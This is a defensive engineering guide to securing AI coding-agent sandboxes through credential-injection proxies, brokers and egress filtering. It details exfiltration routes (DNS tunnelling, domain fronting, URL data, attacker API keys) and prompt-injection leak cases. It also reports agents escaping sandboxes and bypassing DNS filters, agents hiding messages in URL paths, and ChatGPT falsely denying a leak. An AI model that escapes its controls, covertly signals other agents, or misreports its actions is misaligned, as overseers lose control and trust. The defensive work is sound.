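Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine and sends its GitHub traffic through a proxy. When Anthropic introduced the service in October 2025, the proxy checked that each push went to the configured branch, but it no longer does. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the proxy rejects branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, and allows GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session.

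GitHub's own branch rules now have to protect the main branch. Anthropic warns that a rule doesn't block a session if the user's connected GitHub access can bypass it. A repository administrator may have that ability without thinking about it, and the session then has it too.

The proxy also refuses requests to GraphQL, GitHub's query interface. This breaks some common commands, including `gh pr`. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but a likely one is that all GraphQL requests go to one address and include the repository name in the body, so a proxy that matches on paths can't identify the repository.

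For other services, Anthropic now offers network secrets, which give cloud sessions the secrets store they previously lacked. The user lists the hosts that should receive a key, and a proxy adds the key to requests for those hosts after they leave the virtual machine. Listing a host usually also lets sessions connect to it, even if the environment's network settings would otherwise block it. Adding a secret may therefore widen the egress policy. The secret works in every session in that environment, whoever started it.

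Docker Sandboxes run on the developer's computer, where a proxy on the host looks up the credential for each request. Docker can also fetch the credential from a password manager or by running a command. One suggested command, `gh auth token`, supplies the token that the developer's own GitHub tool uses. Reusing that token is convenient, but a separate token created for this purpose is safer.

Docker also warns users to keep the programs that fetch credentials outside any directory the sandbox can write to. Otherwise, hostile code could change one of these programs and have the host run it.

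Cloudflare's outbound Workers are small programs that the operator writes to handle a sandbox's requests. They run on the same machine as the sandbox but outside it. Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* shows how a Worker can look up a different key for each sandbox by its ID. Its GitHub example adds the secret to every request for `github.com`, so an operator who copies it should add checks on the method and path. In Cloudflare's ordinary containers, Workers handle encrypted requests only if the operator turns on HTTPS interception.

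iron-proxy is an open-source proxy. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* explains how the company's Hermes agent uses it with Docker containers. Hermes relies on proxy variables to direct the traffic, and Nous Research acknowledges that a program can bypass the proxy with a direct connection. An operator who wants to control egress as well as protect keys needs to add a firewall.

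| Design | Where the real value is | What code in the sandbox can read | What the proxy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web (GitHub access) | Anthropic's servers, encrypted | A short-lived credential for the session and the placeholder `proxy-injected` | The repository and the kind of push |
| Docker Sandboxes | The host's keychain, or a protected file if there is none | A placeholder such as `proxy-managed` | The host, and for custom secrets the header |
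| Cloudflare outbound Workers | The Worker's settings or a separate key store | No credential | Whatever the operator programs |
| iron-proxy with Hermes | The proxy's own environment, which it can fill from a secrets manager | A token that works only through the proxy | The host and the place in the request |

Users can undo each of these protections. For example, if a Claude Code user sets `GH_TOKEN` to a real token, the token goes into the virtual machine unchanged.

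### Offering one operation instead of a channel

Even with narrow rules, a proxy gives the agent a general way to make authenticated requests. A broker instead offers a single operation, such as "open a pull request", and carries it out with a credential that it never shares. For the bug-fix job, it could work like this:

1. The agent gives the broker its commits, a title and a description.
2. The broker checks which files the commits change. It could refuse changes to `.github/workflows`, where a repository keeps the jobs that GitHub runs automatically.
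3. The broker pushes the commits from its own copy of the repository to the job's branch.
4. It opens the pull request and returns its number.

As with the Git server described earlier, the operator sets the repository and both branches in advance. The agent also never receives GitHub's raw responses, which could contain the token.

Cloudflare's Workers can broker operations too. In *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), the sandbox requests a file from an invented address, `objects.cf`, and the Worker reads it from a storage bucket, using only the folder named after that sandbox's ID. Neither the sandbox nor its request needs a storage credential. The bug-fix tests could read their data this way but couldn't delete it, because the Worker has no code for deletion.

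A person can also complete the operation so that the agent doesn't need to. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* explains that the user can create the pull request from the service's web page after the session ends.

Brokers take more work to build than proxy rules. Each operation needs its own code, and ordinary tools aren't built to call the broker, so the agent needs a new tool or a replacement for the usual command. The broker must also treat everything the agent sends as data. If it built a shell command from the pull request's title, a malicious title could run a command on the machine that holds the token.

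A broker doesn't make the content safe, so someone still has to review the fix before merging it. If the repository is public, outsiders can also read any private data in the description.

### Whether anything is left to steal

Keeping credentials outside the virtual machine does not protect the source code and test data inside it. Vercel's credential injection can also be used with open internet access, which would let hostile code send both anywhere. Vercel's claim that "there's nothing to exfiltrate" even if an attacker compromises the agent is therefore too broad. The claim is more plausible for the credential itself, but code can misuse a credential without reading it and may sometimes be able to recover it.

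#### Misuse of the agent's authority

The proxy authenticates any request that its rules allow, and such a request can have effects outside the service that receives it. For example, Claude Code on the web can use the user's GitHub account to reply to pull request comments. Anthropic warns that some repositories run privileged jobs when a comment appears, so a reply could trigger a job that changes the repository owner's infrastructure.

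The remedy is to limit both the real credential, as in the previous section, and the requests that the proxy will authenticate. Vercel and Cloudflare let the operator change the rules while a sandbox is running, so the operator can limit a credential to the setup phase without putting it in the sandbox.

#### Theft of the placeholder

A placeholder can't authenticate to GitHub directly, but it may work for anyone who can reach the proxy. Nous Research keeps its proxy off the local network, but on Linux other containers on the same host can reach it by default. The proxy's tokens are also the same in every Hermes sandbox and stay valid until the operator replaces them. A token leaked from one container could therefore work in another.

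simedw gives each run its own short-lived proxy token, which also tells the proxy which customer the run belongs to and what it may do. Accepting that token only from the sandbox's own network address would make a stolen copy even less useful.

#### Services that return the credential

A service may include the request's headers in its response, for example in an error message or on a debugging page. The response then carries the real token back into the sandbox. Hostile code could look for such a page.

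Docker addresses this for custom secrets, an experimental feature for services that its standard settings don't cover. The proxy searches the response for the secret and three common encodings of it, and masks any match. It rejects partial responses, probably because code could otherwise request the page in two parts and get half of the secret in each. Docker acknowledges that the filter doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which programs exchange over a lasting connection, and can miss a secret that the service splits or transforms.

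Masking is therefore only a second line of defence. The operator should first limit the credential to the paths the job needs, which usually excludes debugging pages, and refuse the TRACE method, which returns the request to its sender. If a token leaks, a short lifetime limits the damage.

#### Rules that match the wrong host

The same wildcard can match different hostnames depending on the product. In Cloudflare's host lists, `*` matches any sequence of characters, so `*example.com` also matches `badexample.com`, which anyone could register. In Docker's rules, `*` matches one part of a hostname and `**` matches any number of parts.

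Even a correctly written wildcard can be unsafe on a domain that many customers share. A rule that sends a key to every host under `amazonaws.com` would also send it to services that an attacker runs on AWS. Redirects create a similar risk. If an approved host redirects a request and the proxy follows, the proxy may send the credential to the new host.

The remedy is to list exact host names and reapply the rules after every redirect. When a private container registry uses a separate login server, Docker's proxy sends the password only if the server's address exactly matches the configured host and path. Even an extra slash at the end prevents a match.

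#### The proxy as a target

The proxy may hold the keys of every sandbox it serves, and it reads their traffic unencrypted. It also processes any input that hostile code sends it. The proxy can itself become a way out of the sandbox, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left theirs through a package proxy.

Nous Research notes that another process under the same user account could read the real keys from iron-proxy's memory. Someone who stole iron-proxy's CA key and could redirect the sandbox's traffic could also impersonate any website to the programs inside. The CA certificate lasts ten years, and replacing it is a manual job.

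Cloudflare limits this risk by creating a new CA for each sandbox and keeping the CA's private key in a separate process outside the sandbox. Operators can also run the proxy under its own account or on its own machine, give it only the credentials for the current jobs, and install security updates promptly.

The operator must also decide what happens when the proxy fails. By default, Hermes refuses to start a Docker sandbox if iron-proxy is enabled but not running. One setting makes it fail open instead, starting the sandbox with the real keys inside. Loganathan describes the safer behaviour in LangSmith, a platform for building agents, where the proxy rejects a request if the service that supplies its credentials fails.

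### Protocols that make injection difficult

#### Signed requests

A placeholder only works if the program sends the credential as text. AWS's Signature Version 4 (SigV4) never sends the secret key. The program uses it to compute a signature:

signing key = HMAC(HMAC(HMAC(HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date), region), service), "aws4_request")

signature = HMAC(signing key, time and scope + hash of the request)

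HMAC combines a key and a message into a value that nobody can compute without the key. The signature covers the request's method, path, chosen headers and usually its body. If the program signs a request with a placeholder instead of the real secret key, AWS rejects the signature, and the request contains no placeholder for the proxy to replace.

The proxy could remove the signature and sign the request again with the real key. This is harder for large uploads that a program signs in pieces, because each piece's signature depends on the previous one.

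For the test data, it is simpler to have a broker create a presigned URL, which includes a signature for one operation on one object. Code in the sandbox can copy the URL, but the URL works only for that operation on that object, and only until it expires.

Nous Research has not solved this case. If an operator passes AWS keys to a Hermes sandbox, the real keys stay in the sandbox, and the proxy still starts and only gives a warning.

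#### OAuth tokens that need renewal

With OAuth, a program regularly uses its refresh token to get a new access token. The new token arrives in the body of a response, so a proxy that changes only request headers would let it into the sandbox.

Docker's proxy detects these exchanges for supported agents and sends placeholders to the sandbox instead of the new tokens. Whoever writes the sandbox configuration can turn this off, and the sandbox then receives the real tokens.

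Loganathan describes an alternative in which the sandbox takes no part in renewal. When the proxy needs a token, it calls a service that the operator runs. That service renews the token or creates one for the current user, then returns the headers to add to requests, which the proxy keeps for a set time. This can also work for Google service accounts, which normally use a private key to request tokens, as long as the program in the sandbox will start without the real key file.

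#### SSH

An SSH client logs in by signing a value that is unique to the connection, so the proxy has no password to replace. Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent into the sandbox by default, but configurations in its newest format must request this. Hostile code in the sandbox can then request signatures from the SSH agent, as described earlier.

For the bug-fix job, Git can use HTTPS instead. One Git setting rewrites SSH addresses as HTTPS addresses, and the proxy can then add a token as usual.

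#### Databases

Databases such as PostgreSQL and Redis have their own protocols, and Vercel points out that an HTTP proxy breaks them. PostgreSQL's usual login combines the password with random values from both sides, so the password never appears in the traffic. Cloudflare's Workers handle only web traffic on the standard ports. Other traffic bypasses them unless the operator turns off general internet access, which blocks that traffic.

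A database proxy outside the sandbox can log in to the database with the real password, while the sandbox connects to the proxy with a separate, limited account. For most tests, though, a disposable database inside the sandbox is better.

#### Pinned certificates

Some programs pin certificates, meaning they accept only a particular certificate for a service. simedw notes that these programs may reject the proxy even when the sandbox trusts the proxy's CA.

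If the program lets the operator change the service's address, interception may be unnecessary. With nono_proxy, the agent sends an unencrypted request to a local address such as `http://localhost:PORT/openai/v1/chat`, and the proxy makes the encrypted connection to OpenAI. If the address is fixed, the operator can exempt that service from interception and give the program a short-lived credential.

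### Comparing the three methods

Cloudflare argues, fairly, that many services don't accept identity tokens, so operators who want short-lived credentials often have to build their own token exchange. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the alternative.

Proxies also take work to run reliably. simedw found that Anthropic's software library hung when a connection failed partway through a streamed response, so the proxy now sends an error message before closing the connection. By default, Linux can also take about two hours to detect a silently dropped connection, and simedw had to shorten this to seconds.

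| | Injection | Brokered operation | Short-lived token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Code can't read the credential unless a service returns it or the proxy has a flaw | Code can't read the credential and doesn't receive the service's raw responses | Code can copy the token and use it until it expires |
| Misuse | Any request the rules permit | One operation, possibly with harmful content | Anything the token permits |
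| Compatibility | Most programs that send a key over HTTPS | Only tools written for the broker | Most programs, if the service can issue such tokens |
| Operating cost | A proxy, its certificates and its rules | Code for every operation | An issuer, plus renewals during long jobs |
| Best case | Frequent calls to a web API | A few actions with serious consequences | Programs and protocols that a proxy can't handle |

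An operator can use all three in one job. The bug-fix agent calls its model constantly and sends the key in a simple header, so injection suits the model API. The push and the pull request happen once, at the end, and affect other people, so a broker is worth the effort. If the tests use AWS's library to read the bucket, temporary credentials for that bucket are easier than a proxy that re-signs every request.

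## Restricting outbound traffic

To stop hostile code from sending source code and test data out of the sandbox, the operator needs an egress policy that refuses every connection except the few the job requires. The policy's strength depends on how much of each connection the operator's filter can inspect and whether code in the sandbox can bypass it.

### What each filter can inspect

Suppose the bug-fix agent downloads the package `lodash` from the npm registry. Without a proxy, the download works like this:

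1. The package manager asks a DNS resolver for the address of `registry.npmjs.org`.
2. It opens a connection to that address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.
3. It starts a TLS handshake. The first message contains the server's name, because one machine may host many sites and has to choose the right certificate. This field is the server name indication (SNI), and it normally travels unencrypted.
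4. Once encryption starts, the package manager sends its HTTP request, with the method GET and the path `/lodash`.

The operator can place a filter at any of these steps.

| Control | What it can inspect | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| DNS filter | The name in a lookup | Connections that need no lookup or use another resolver |
| Packet filter | The address and port | Which site the code contacts at a shared address |
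| TLS filter | The server name in the handshake | False or encrypted names, and the whole HTTP request |
| Intercepting proxy | The method, path, headers and body | Programs that reject its certificate, and disguised data |

A DNS filter blocks lookups of names that aren't on the allowlist. It doesn't control the connection itself, so code that already has an IP address can connect without a lookup. Code can also send its queries to a different resolver, possibly inside an ordinary encrypted web connection (DNS over HTTPS). A DNS filter therefore needs to be used with a packet filter.

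Packet filters cover every program and most protocols, but they identify destinations only by address. Many websites share addresses because they use the same content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers deliver its customers' pages. If the registry uses a CDN, a rule that permits the registry's address may also permit an attacker's site on the same CDN. Addresses also change, so a fixed list eventually blocks legitimate downloads.

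A TLS filter can tell those sites apart by the server name in the handshake, but the client supplies that name, so hostile code can give a false one. For example, code could connect to an attacker's machine and give the registry's name. The filter can prevent this by looking up the name itself and connecting only to the address it finds.

That check doesn't stop domain fronting, in which code connects to a CDN, gives a permitted site's name in the handshake, and names a different site in the encrypted request. The CDN delivers the request to the second site, but the filter reads only the first name. Some CDNs refuse requests whose names don't match, but the operator can't rely on every CDN to do so.

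Encrypted Client Hello, a newer extension to TLS, hides the real server name from the filter and shows only a general name belonging to the CDN. The operator's resolver can withhold the keys clients need for this, and most programs then send the real name unencrypted. Hostile code could include the keys, so the filter should also block connections that show the CDN's general name.

An intercepting proxy decrypts the request, so it can compare the hostname in the handshake with the one in the request and stop domain fronting. It can also permit downloads but refuse uploads, and it is the natural place to inject credentials. It still can't recognise every secret, because code can encrypt or disguise data before putting it in a permitted request.

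### Optional and enforced proxies

A program that uses a proxy sends it the name `registry.npmjs.org` and the port. The proxy, not the program, then looks up the registry's address, connects to it and relays the encrypted traffic. The program usually finds the proxy through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`.

Hostile code can ignore these variables, and some ordinary programs never read them. If the sandbox also has a normal network connection, both kinds of program reach the internet directly, and the proxy has no record of it.

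On Linux, a network namespace can make the proxy compulsory. It gives a group of processes their own network interfaces, addresses and routes. A new namespace has only a loopback interface, so its processes can contact one another but nothing outside. The operator then provides one exit, such as a Unix socket connected to a proxy on the host. Programs in the sandbox still need the proxy variables to find the exit, but a program that ignores them cannot connect to anything outside.

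A firewall outside the sandbox can have the same effect for a container or virtual machine. Docker's *Network policies* describes giving each sandbox a filtering proxy and blocking all direct TCP and UDP connections to external services.

### Claude Code's network sandbox

Claude Code filters the network traffic of its shell commands with proxies outside the sandbox. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap to create the network namespace and socat, a small relay program, to carry traffic out of it. A sandboxed download works as follows:

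1. The package manager reads the proxy variables and connects to a local port inside the sandbox.
2. The relay passes the connection through a Unix socket to a proxy outside.
3. The proxy compares the requested host name with the allowed domains.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy connects to the registry. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user or refuses the request, depending on its settings.

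macOS has no network namespaces, so a sandboxed command there uses the Mac's ordinary network. *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime*, an online guide to the software, explains that the proxies listen on local ports and that a Seatbelt profile, generated for the sandbox, enforces the restrictions. On both systems, one proxy handles web traffic and another uses SOCKS5, a general protocol for relaying connections.

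Claude Code does not pre-approve any domains. An operator can add domains to `allowedDomains` and use `deniedDomains` to block some of those that a wildcard would otherwise allow. An organisation can set `allowManagedDomainsOnly` so that Claude Code ignores individual developers' additions and blocks unlisted domains without asking.

The proxy reads only the host name that the client supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that domain fronting may therefore allow access to hosts outside the allowlist. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an older edition of the same documentation, gives the same warning but elsewhere says, less accurately, that a manipulated Claude Code "cannot contact any domains not explicitly allowed". Operators who need stronger filtering can route Claude Code's traffic through their own intercepting proxy.

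#### When a component is missing

macOS includes Seatbelt, but Linux users have to install bubblewrap and socat. Installing them may not be enough, because the default security policy in Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. Native Windows has no sandbox at all, although Claude Code can use the Linux one inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2.

If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs without it. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` prevents Claude Code from starting in that case. Every unattended job should have this setting, since nobody is there to read the warning.

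Another component, a seccomp filter that restricts system calls, is optional. Without it, the network namespace still works, but the sandbox doesn't block connections to Unix sockets on the host. One of those sockets may belong to a program with full internet access, such as the container engine discussed earlier.

#### Commands that leave the sandbox

When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside the sandbox. The retry needs the user's approval unless a permission rule already allows the command. The operator can turn off these retries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`.

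Even then, developers can add commands to the `excludedCommands` list, and those commands always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic provides no way for an organisation to lock this list. To stop developers from weakening the egress policy, a company therefore needs a boundary around all of Claude Code, such as a virtual machine whose network the company controls.

### Default deny beyond ordinary web traffic

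A default-deny policy blocks all outbound traffic that no rule permits. It's easy to write one that covers only ordinary web connections and leaves other routes open.

| Traffic | Why it needs a rule |
|---|---|
| IPv6 | It reaches the same internet through different addresses, and some firewall tools keep its rules separate from those for IPv4 |
| UDP | It carries most DNS queries, as well as QUIC, the transport for the newest version of HTTP |
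| Link-local addresses | They include the cloud metadata service and other machines on the same network segment |
| Private addresses | They often lead to internal databases and administration pages |
| ICMP | It carries network diagnostics such as ping, whose packets can also hold data |

The Linux tool `iptables` filters only IPv4 traffic. If an operator uses it to block everything except connections to the proxy, and the machine also has an IPv6 address, code can still reach any server that supports IPv6. To prevent this, the operator has to add matching rules with `ip6tables`, use a newer tool that covers both, or turn off IPv6 in the sandbox.

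The private IPv4 ranges are 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16, and the IPv6 equivalent is fc00::/7. If the proxy has a private address, the operator should permit only that address and port, because permitting the whole range would also let the sandbox reach every internal service in it.

A container with network administration rights can delete the rules in its own namespace, so the operator should withhold those rights or put the rules on the host.

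The proxy needs its own rules for private addresses, as it does for the metadata address. A public name can point to a private address, and whoever controls the name can change where it points at any time. The proxy should look up the name once, check that the address is public, and connect to that same address. If it looks up the name again before connecting, the second lookup could return a private address.

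### Why the policy must cover name lookups

Code can leak data through DNS even when network rules block every connection to the attacker. Suppose the sandbox can send queries only to the company's own resolver. Hostile code looks up a name such as `stolen-data.attacker.example`. The resolver has no record of that name, so it forwards the query to the name server for `attacker.example`, which the attacker runs. The attacker reads the data from the query and can put instructions in the answer.

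Very little capacity is enough for a credential. An AWS key pair consists of a 20-character key identifier and a 40-character secret key, or 60 characters in total. A DNS name can have up to 253 characters, and each label, the part between two dots, can have up to 63. With a dot and the 16 characters of `attacker.example`, the length is:

60 + 1 + 16 = 77 characters

A secret key can contain symbols that don't suit a host name, and DNS ignores the difference between capital and small letters. Code can avoid both problems by writing the keys in hexadecimal, which doubles their length to 120 characters and requires two labels:

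60 + 1 + 60 + 1 + 16 = 138 characters

The whole key pair still fits in one query, with 115 characters to spare, so a limit on the number or rate of queries can't protect it unless the limit is zero.

Volume limits do slow the exfiltration of larger data. A full-length DNS name under `attacker.example` can carry 116 bytes encoded in hexadecimal, so 10 MB of source code would need about 86,000 queries. If the resolver forwarded only 100 unfamiliar names an hour, the transfer would take about 36 days.

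The simplest defence is to give the sandbox no DNS. Programs that use a proxy don't need it, because the proxy looks up names for them. But the proxy must check its allowlist before looking up a name. If it does the lookup first, any data encoded in the name has already been delivered, even if the proxy then refuses the connection.

Some programs need DNS, for example to reach a database that the proxy can't handle. The operator can provide a resolver that answers only for listed names and refuses all other queries without forwarding them. The packet filter should block every other resolver. In the September 2026 training run mentioned earlier, an agent got past DNS filtering. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes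 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### DNS leaks from hosted code interpreters

Two large providers left DNS open in sandboxes that they described as isolated. In both cases, security researchers used DNS to take data out of the sandbox and run commands inside it.

#### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS originally advertised the Sandbox mode of AgentCore's code interpreter as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026) had an interpreter in this mode request a web address on a test domain. The connection failed, but the researchers' server received the DNS query.

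The researchers then built a two-way channel from DNS queries and answers. They used it to run commands in the interpreter and copy sample customer records and made-up API keys from an S3 bucket that the interpreter's role had permission to read. Such access is a common risk because the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket and every entry in the account's secrets manager.

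The demonstration put its instructions in a spreadsheet that an AI agent would read before writing code. BeyondTrust also notes that the interpreter includes more than 270 third-party packages, any of which could contain hostile code. The researchers owned the account, the bucket and the data, and BeyondTrust reports no attack by an outsider.

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but withdrew it by mid-November. In December, AWS decided to change the documentation instead, saying that Sandbox mode needs DNS to reach S3. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the leak in April.

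According to AWS, the interpreter needed DNS to reach S3, but a resolver restricted to S3's names would have met that need without resolving unrelated ones.

#### ChatGPT

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a similar leak in the environment where ChatGPT runs Python code. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access from this environment, but DNS lookups still worked.

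A single malicious prompt could make ChatGPT leak information from later messages in the same conversation. An attacker could present such a prompt as a productivity trick for users to copy, or build it into a custom version of ChatGPT. In Check Point's demonstration, a custom "personal doctor" analysed a patient's lab results and sent the patient's name and its medical assessment to the researchers' server.

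ChatGPT normally asks the user before it sends data to an outside service through an approved integration. It gave no warning here because neither the model nor the software around it treated a DNS lookup as a data transfer. When the user asked whether the uploaded data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT wrongly said that it had not. Operators should therefore look for leaks in network logs instead of asking the model.

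OpenAI had already found the underlying problem on its own and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the problem maliciously.

BeyondTrust and Check Point both sell security products or services and chose dramatic demonstrations, but AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's results and OpenAI confirmed the problem to Check Point.

### Defaults in three hosted services

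Hosted services apply an egress policy before the customer configures anything. The table compares three of them, using documentation and statements from spring 2026.

| | Codex cloud | GitHub Copilot cloud agent | AgentCore code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access while the agent works | None by default | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended allowlist by default | Everything in Public mode, S3 in Sandbox mode, the customer's rules in VPC mode |
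| Finer control | Domains and HTTP methods | Domains, or addresses down to a path | Network and DNS rules in VPC mode |
| Stated limits | Turning access on creates risks such as prompt injection and data theft | The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, and a sophisticated attack may bypass it | Only VPC mode gives complete isolation and control of DNS |

According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex cloud customers who turn on internet access for the agent can choose a preset that permits about 70 domains developers commonly use for dependencies, or one that permits every domain. They can also limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally only read data.

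OpenAI gives an example in which a GitHub issue asks the agent to run a script that posts the latest commit to an outside server. Codex blocks this by default because the agent has no internet access. If access is on, an allowlist that omits the server would still block the request, as would the limit on HTTP methods, because the script uses POST. The method limit alone wouldn't protect a short secret, since code can put one in the URL of a GET request.

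GitHub gives its agent internet access but restricts that access with a firewall. The recommended allowlist covers package registries, operating system packages, container registries and several other kinds of host, so common installations work immediately. The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or customer-configured setup steps, so a malicious dependency installed during setup could contact any host.

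By default, each repository's administrators can add their own entries to GitHub's allowlist, but the organisation can prevent this. An entry for a domain also covers its subdomains. If a job needs only one project on a server, an entry with the full URL, including the path, gives narrower access.

Codex cloud has the safest default while the agent is working, although its setup phase has unrestricted network access. GitHub's default is more convenient but leaves more destinations available for misuse. AgentCore customers have to choose a mode. Those with sensitive data should prefer VPC mode, where they write the rules for a private network themselves. This takes more expertise than using the other two products, and a mistake in the rules can leave the interpreter more exposed than it would be in Sandbox mode.

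The local version of Codex is also offline by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Turning on network access doesn't enforce domain rules. The user has to turn on a separate proxy feature for that.

### What restrictions cost

The most common problem is that the policy blocks something a job needs, and the job fails. For example, a package from the npm registry may download a compiled program from another site during installation. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains to allow can take trial and error. GitHub makes this easier by adding a pull request warning that lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

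An incomplete allowlist can cause a blocked request, but so can hostile code. Before adding a host, the operator should find out which package needs it and why. Downloading the dependencies before the agent starts, or using an internal copy of the registry, is often better. The agent then needs fewer outside hosts, though it may be unable to add a new package by itself.

Some programs fail for other reasons. Claude Code's sandbox can't run `docker`, and the testing tool `jest` can hang unless the user turns off its file watcher. On macOS, programs written in Go, such as `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform`, may reject valid certificates. Anthropic suggests excluding these programs from the sandbox. Doing so removes their network restrictions, which are especially important because these programs often hold GitHub or cloud credentials.

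An intercepting proxy causes the certificate problems described in the previous section. A proxy that checks only host names avoids them but doesn't prevent domain fronting. For the bug-fix job, interception is most useful for the code-hosting service, where the proxy can tell repositories apart by their URL paths.

A proxy also adds delay. A host-name proxy adds an extra connection, and an intercepting proxy also completes a second TLS handshake. If this added 20 milliseconds to each new connection, an installation that opened 300 connections one after another would take six seconds longer. Most package managers reuse connections or open several at once, which reduces the added time. Anthropic describes its sandbox's overhead as minimal but gives no measurements, so operators whose jobs open many connections should time them with and without the proxy.

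### Approval prompts that users stop reading

The operator can keep some jobs from failing by letting a person approve each new host. This works poorly if the prompts are frequent, because people start to approve them without reading. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox partly to reduce permission prompts, and reported that it cut them by 84% in internal use. That figure is plausible because, in the sandbox's auto-allow mode, commands that stay within the sandbox's limits run without a prompt. In regular permissions mode, sandboxed commands still go through the usual approval process, so users shouldn't expect the same reduction.

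Anthropic published no details of how it measured the figure, such as the number of developers, the kinds of work they did or the settings they used. It also didn't report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Anthropic's staff know the product unusually well, and a project with many outside dependencies might produce more prompts about new domains.

Each remaining prompt can also have a larger effect. Before sandboxing, a careless click typically approved one command. When a user approves a new domain, Claude Code can add it to the allowed list, and later commands can reach it without another prompt. Approving a retry outside the sandbox removes the sandbox's restrictions from that command.

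An approval prompt may not help the developer decide whether to allow a connection. An unfamiliar host name could belong to a CDN that a package needs or to an attacker, and the agent's explanation of why it needs the host may come from an injected instruction. An operator can investigate the name once, before the job starts, and more carefully than a developer who is in the middle of other work.

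For a routine job such as the bug fix, the operator should therefore approve the hosts in advance and have the sandbox refuse all others without prompting. Prompts are more useful in exploratory work, where nobody can list the hosts beforehand. They should be rare and show which program made the request, and each approval should apply to only one session.

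## What can pass through an allowed destination

A default-deny policy stops connections to unlisted hosts, but data can still reach an outsider through a listed host, because the host name identifies the service and not the customer who receives the data. Some services also contact other machines for their callers, so hostile code may be able to affect destinations that the policy blocks.

### One host name, many customers

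Code hosts, storage services and model APIs are usually multi-tenant, meaning they serve many customers through the same host names and separate them by account. If a malicious dependency in the bug-fix sandbox contains a GitHub token from an outsider's account, it can push the team's private code to the outsider's repository over the connection to GitHub that the job needs. A filter that checks only host names can't distinguish this push from the agent's own.

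All four services in the job have this weakness.

| Permitted service | How data could reach an outsider | What the policy should specify |
|---|---|---|
| Model API | An upload with the outsider's API key | The operator's account |
| Code host | A push with the outsider's token, or a comment on the outsider's public repository | The account, the repository and the operation |
| Package registry | A package published from the outsider's account | Downloads only |
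| Storage service | An upload to the outsider's bucket | The bucket, for reading only |

The policy has to restrict both the account that sends a request and the resource that receives it, because checking the account isn't always enough. An agent can comment on an outsider's public repository with the operator's own token, which a credential-injecting proxy might add. An outsider's bucket may accept anonymous uploads, which need no key.

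Ready-made allowlists often contain multi-tenant hosts. OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset for Codex cloud includes `github.com`, `gitlab.com`, `bitbucket.org`, `azure.com` and `google.com`. According to PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, researchers have demonstrated techniques for exfiltrating data through hosts in this preset, and those techniques still work. PromptArmor sells monitoring for AI products, but anyone can check the list. Limiting Codex to read-only HTTP methods would block ordinary uploads to these hosts.

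A platform may also permit hosts that the operator never listed. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* describes an April 2026 test in which researchers allowed a session in Anthropic's hosted agent service to reach only `api.github.com`. The session's proxy token listed six more hosts, including `api.anthropic.com` and the error-reporting service `sentry.io`. None of the six appeared in the configuration that the service returned. Any process in the sandbox could read the token and learn which hosts to try. Pluto Security accepts that the platform needs some of these connections, and it didn't demonstrate a leak through them. The service was in public beta, so its behaviour may have changed.

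### Data in the URL of a read request

Code limited to reading methods can still put data in a URL. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the URLs that visitors request. Embrace The Red's researcher reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, and Microsoft responded that May by restricting the images Bing Chat could load.

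A URL can carry much more data than a DNS query. Suppose a server accepts 8,000 characters of data in a URL. Base64, a common text encoding, uses four characters for every three bytes, so each request can carry 6,000 bytes. Sending 10 MB of source code would take about 1,700 requests, compared with about 86,000 DNS queries in the previous section's example.

On a permitted host, the outsider also needs a way to see the request. The company that runs the service normally keeps its logs to itself, but some services give customers logs of requests for the customers' own pages or files. For example, the owner of an S3 bucket can turn on such logs.

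A service may also display the requested names to other users. OpenAI found that some agents in training put messages for one another in URL paths, which a shared index page then stored. One illustrative path contains the answer to one test question and a request for the answer to another.

For package downloads, the proxy can check each path against the project's lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency. Hostile code then can't invent a path. The operator has to take the lock file from a trusted copy of the repository, because code in the sandbox could edit the copy there. Checking paths against a list doesn't work for open-ended web research, where nobody knows the URLs in advance.

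### The Anthropic API disclosures

Between October 2025 and March 2026, security researchers published three demonstrations in which data left Claude's environment through Anthropic's API. In each one, Claude followed hidden instructions to upload the user's data to the Files API with the attacker's API key. The Files API stores files in the account that owns the key, so the data went to the attacker's account.

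The October demonstration, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, targeted the environment where Claude runs code for chat users. Its default network setting was called "Package managers only", but the allowlist also included `api.anthropic.com`. A document with hidden instructions made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it. According to the API's documentation, each upload could be up to 30 MB.

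Embrace The Red reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such leaks were in scope and that it shouldn't have closed the report.

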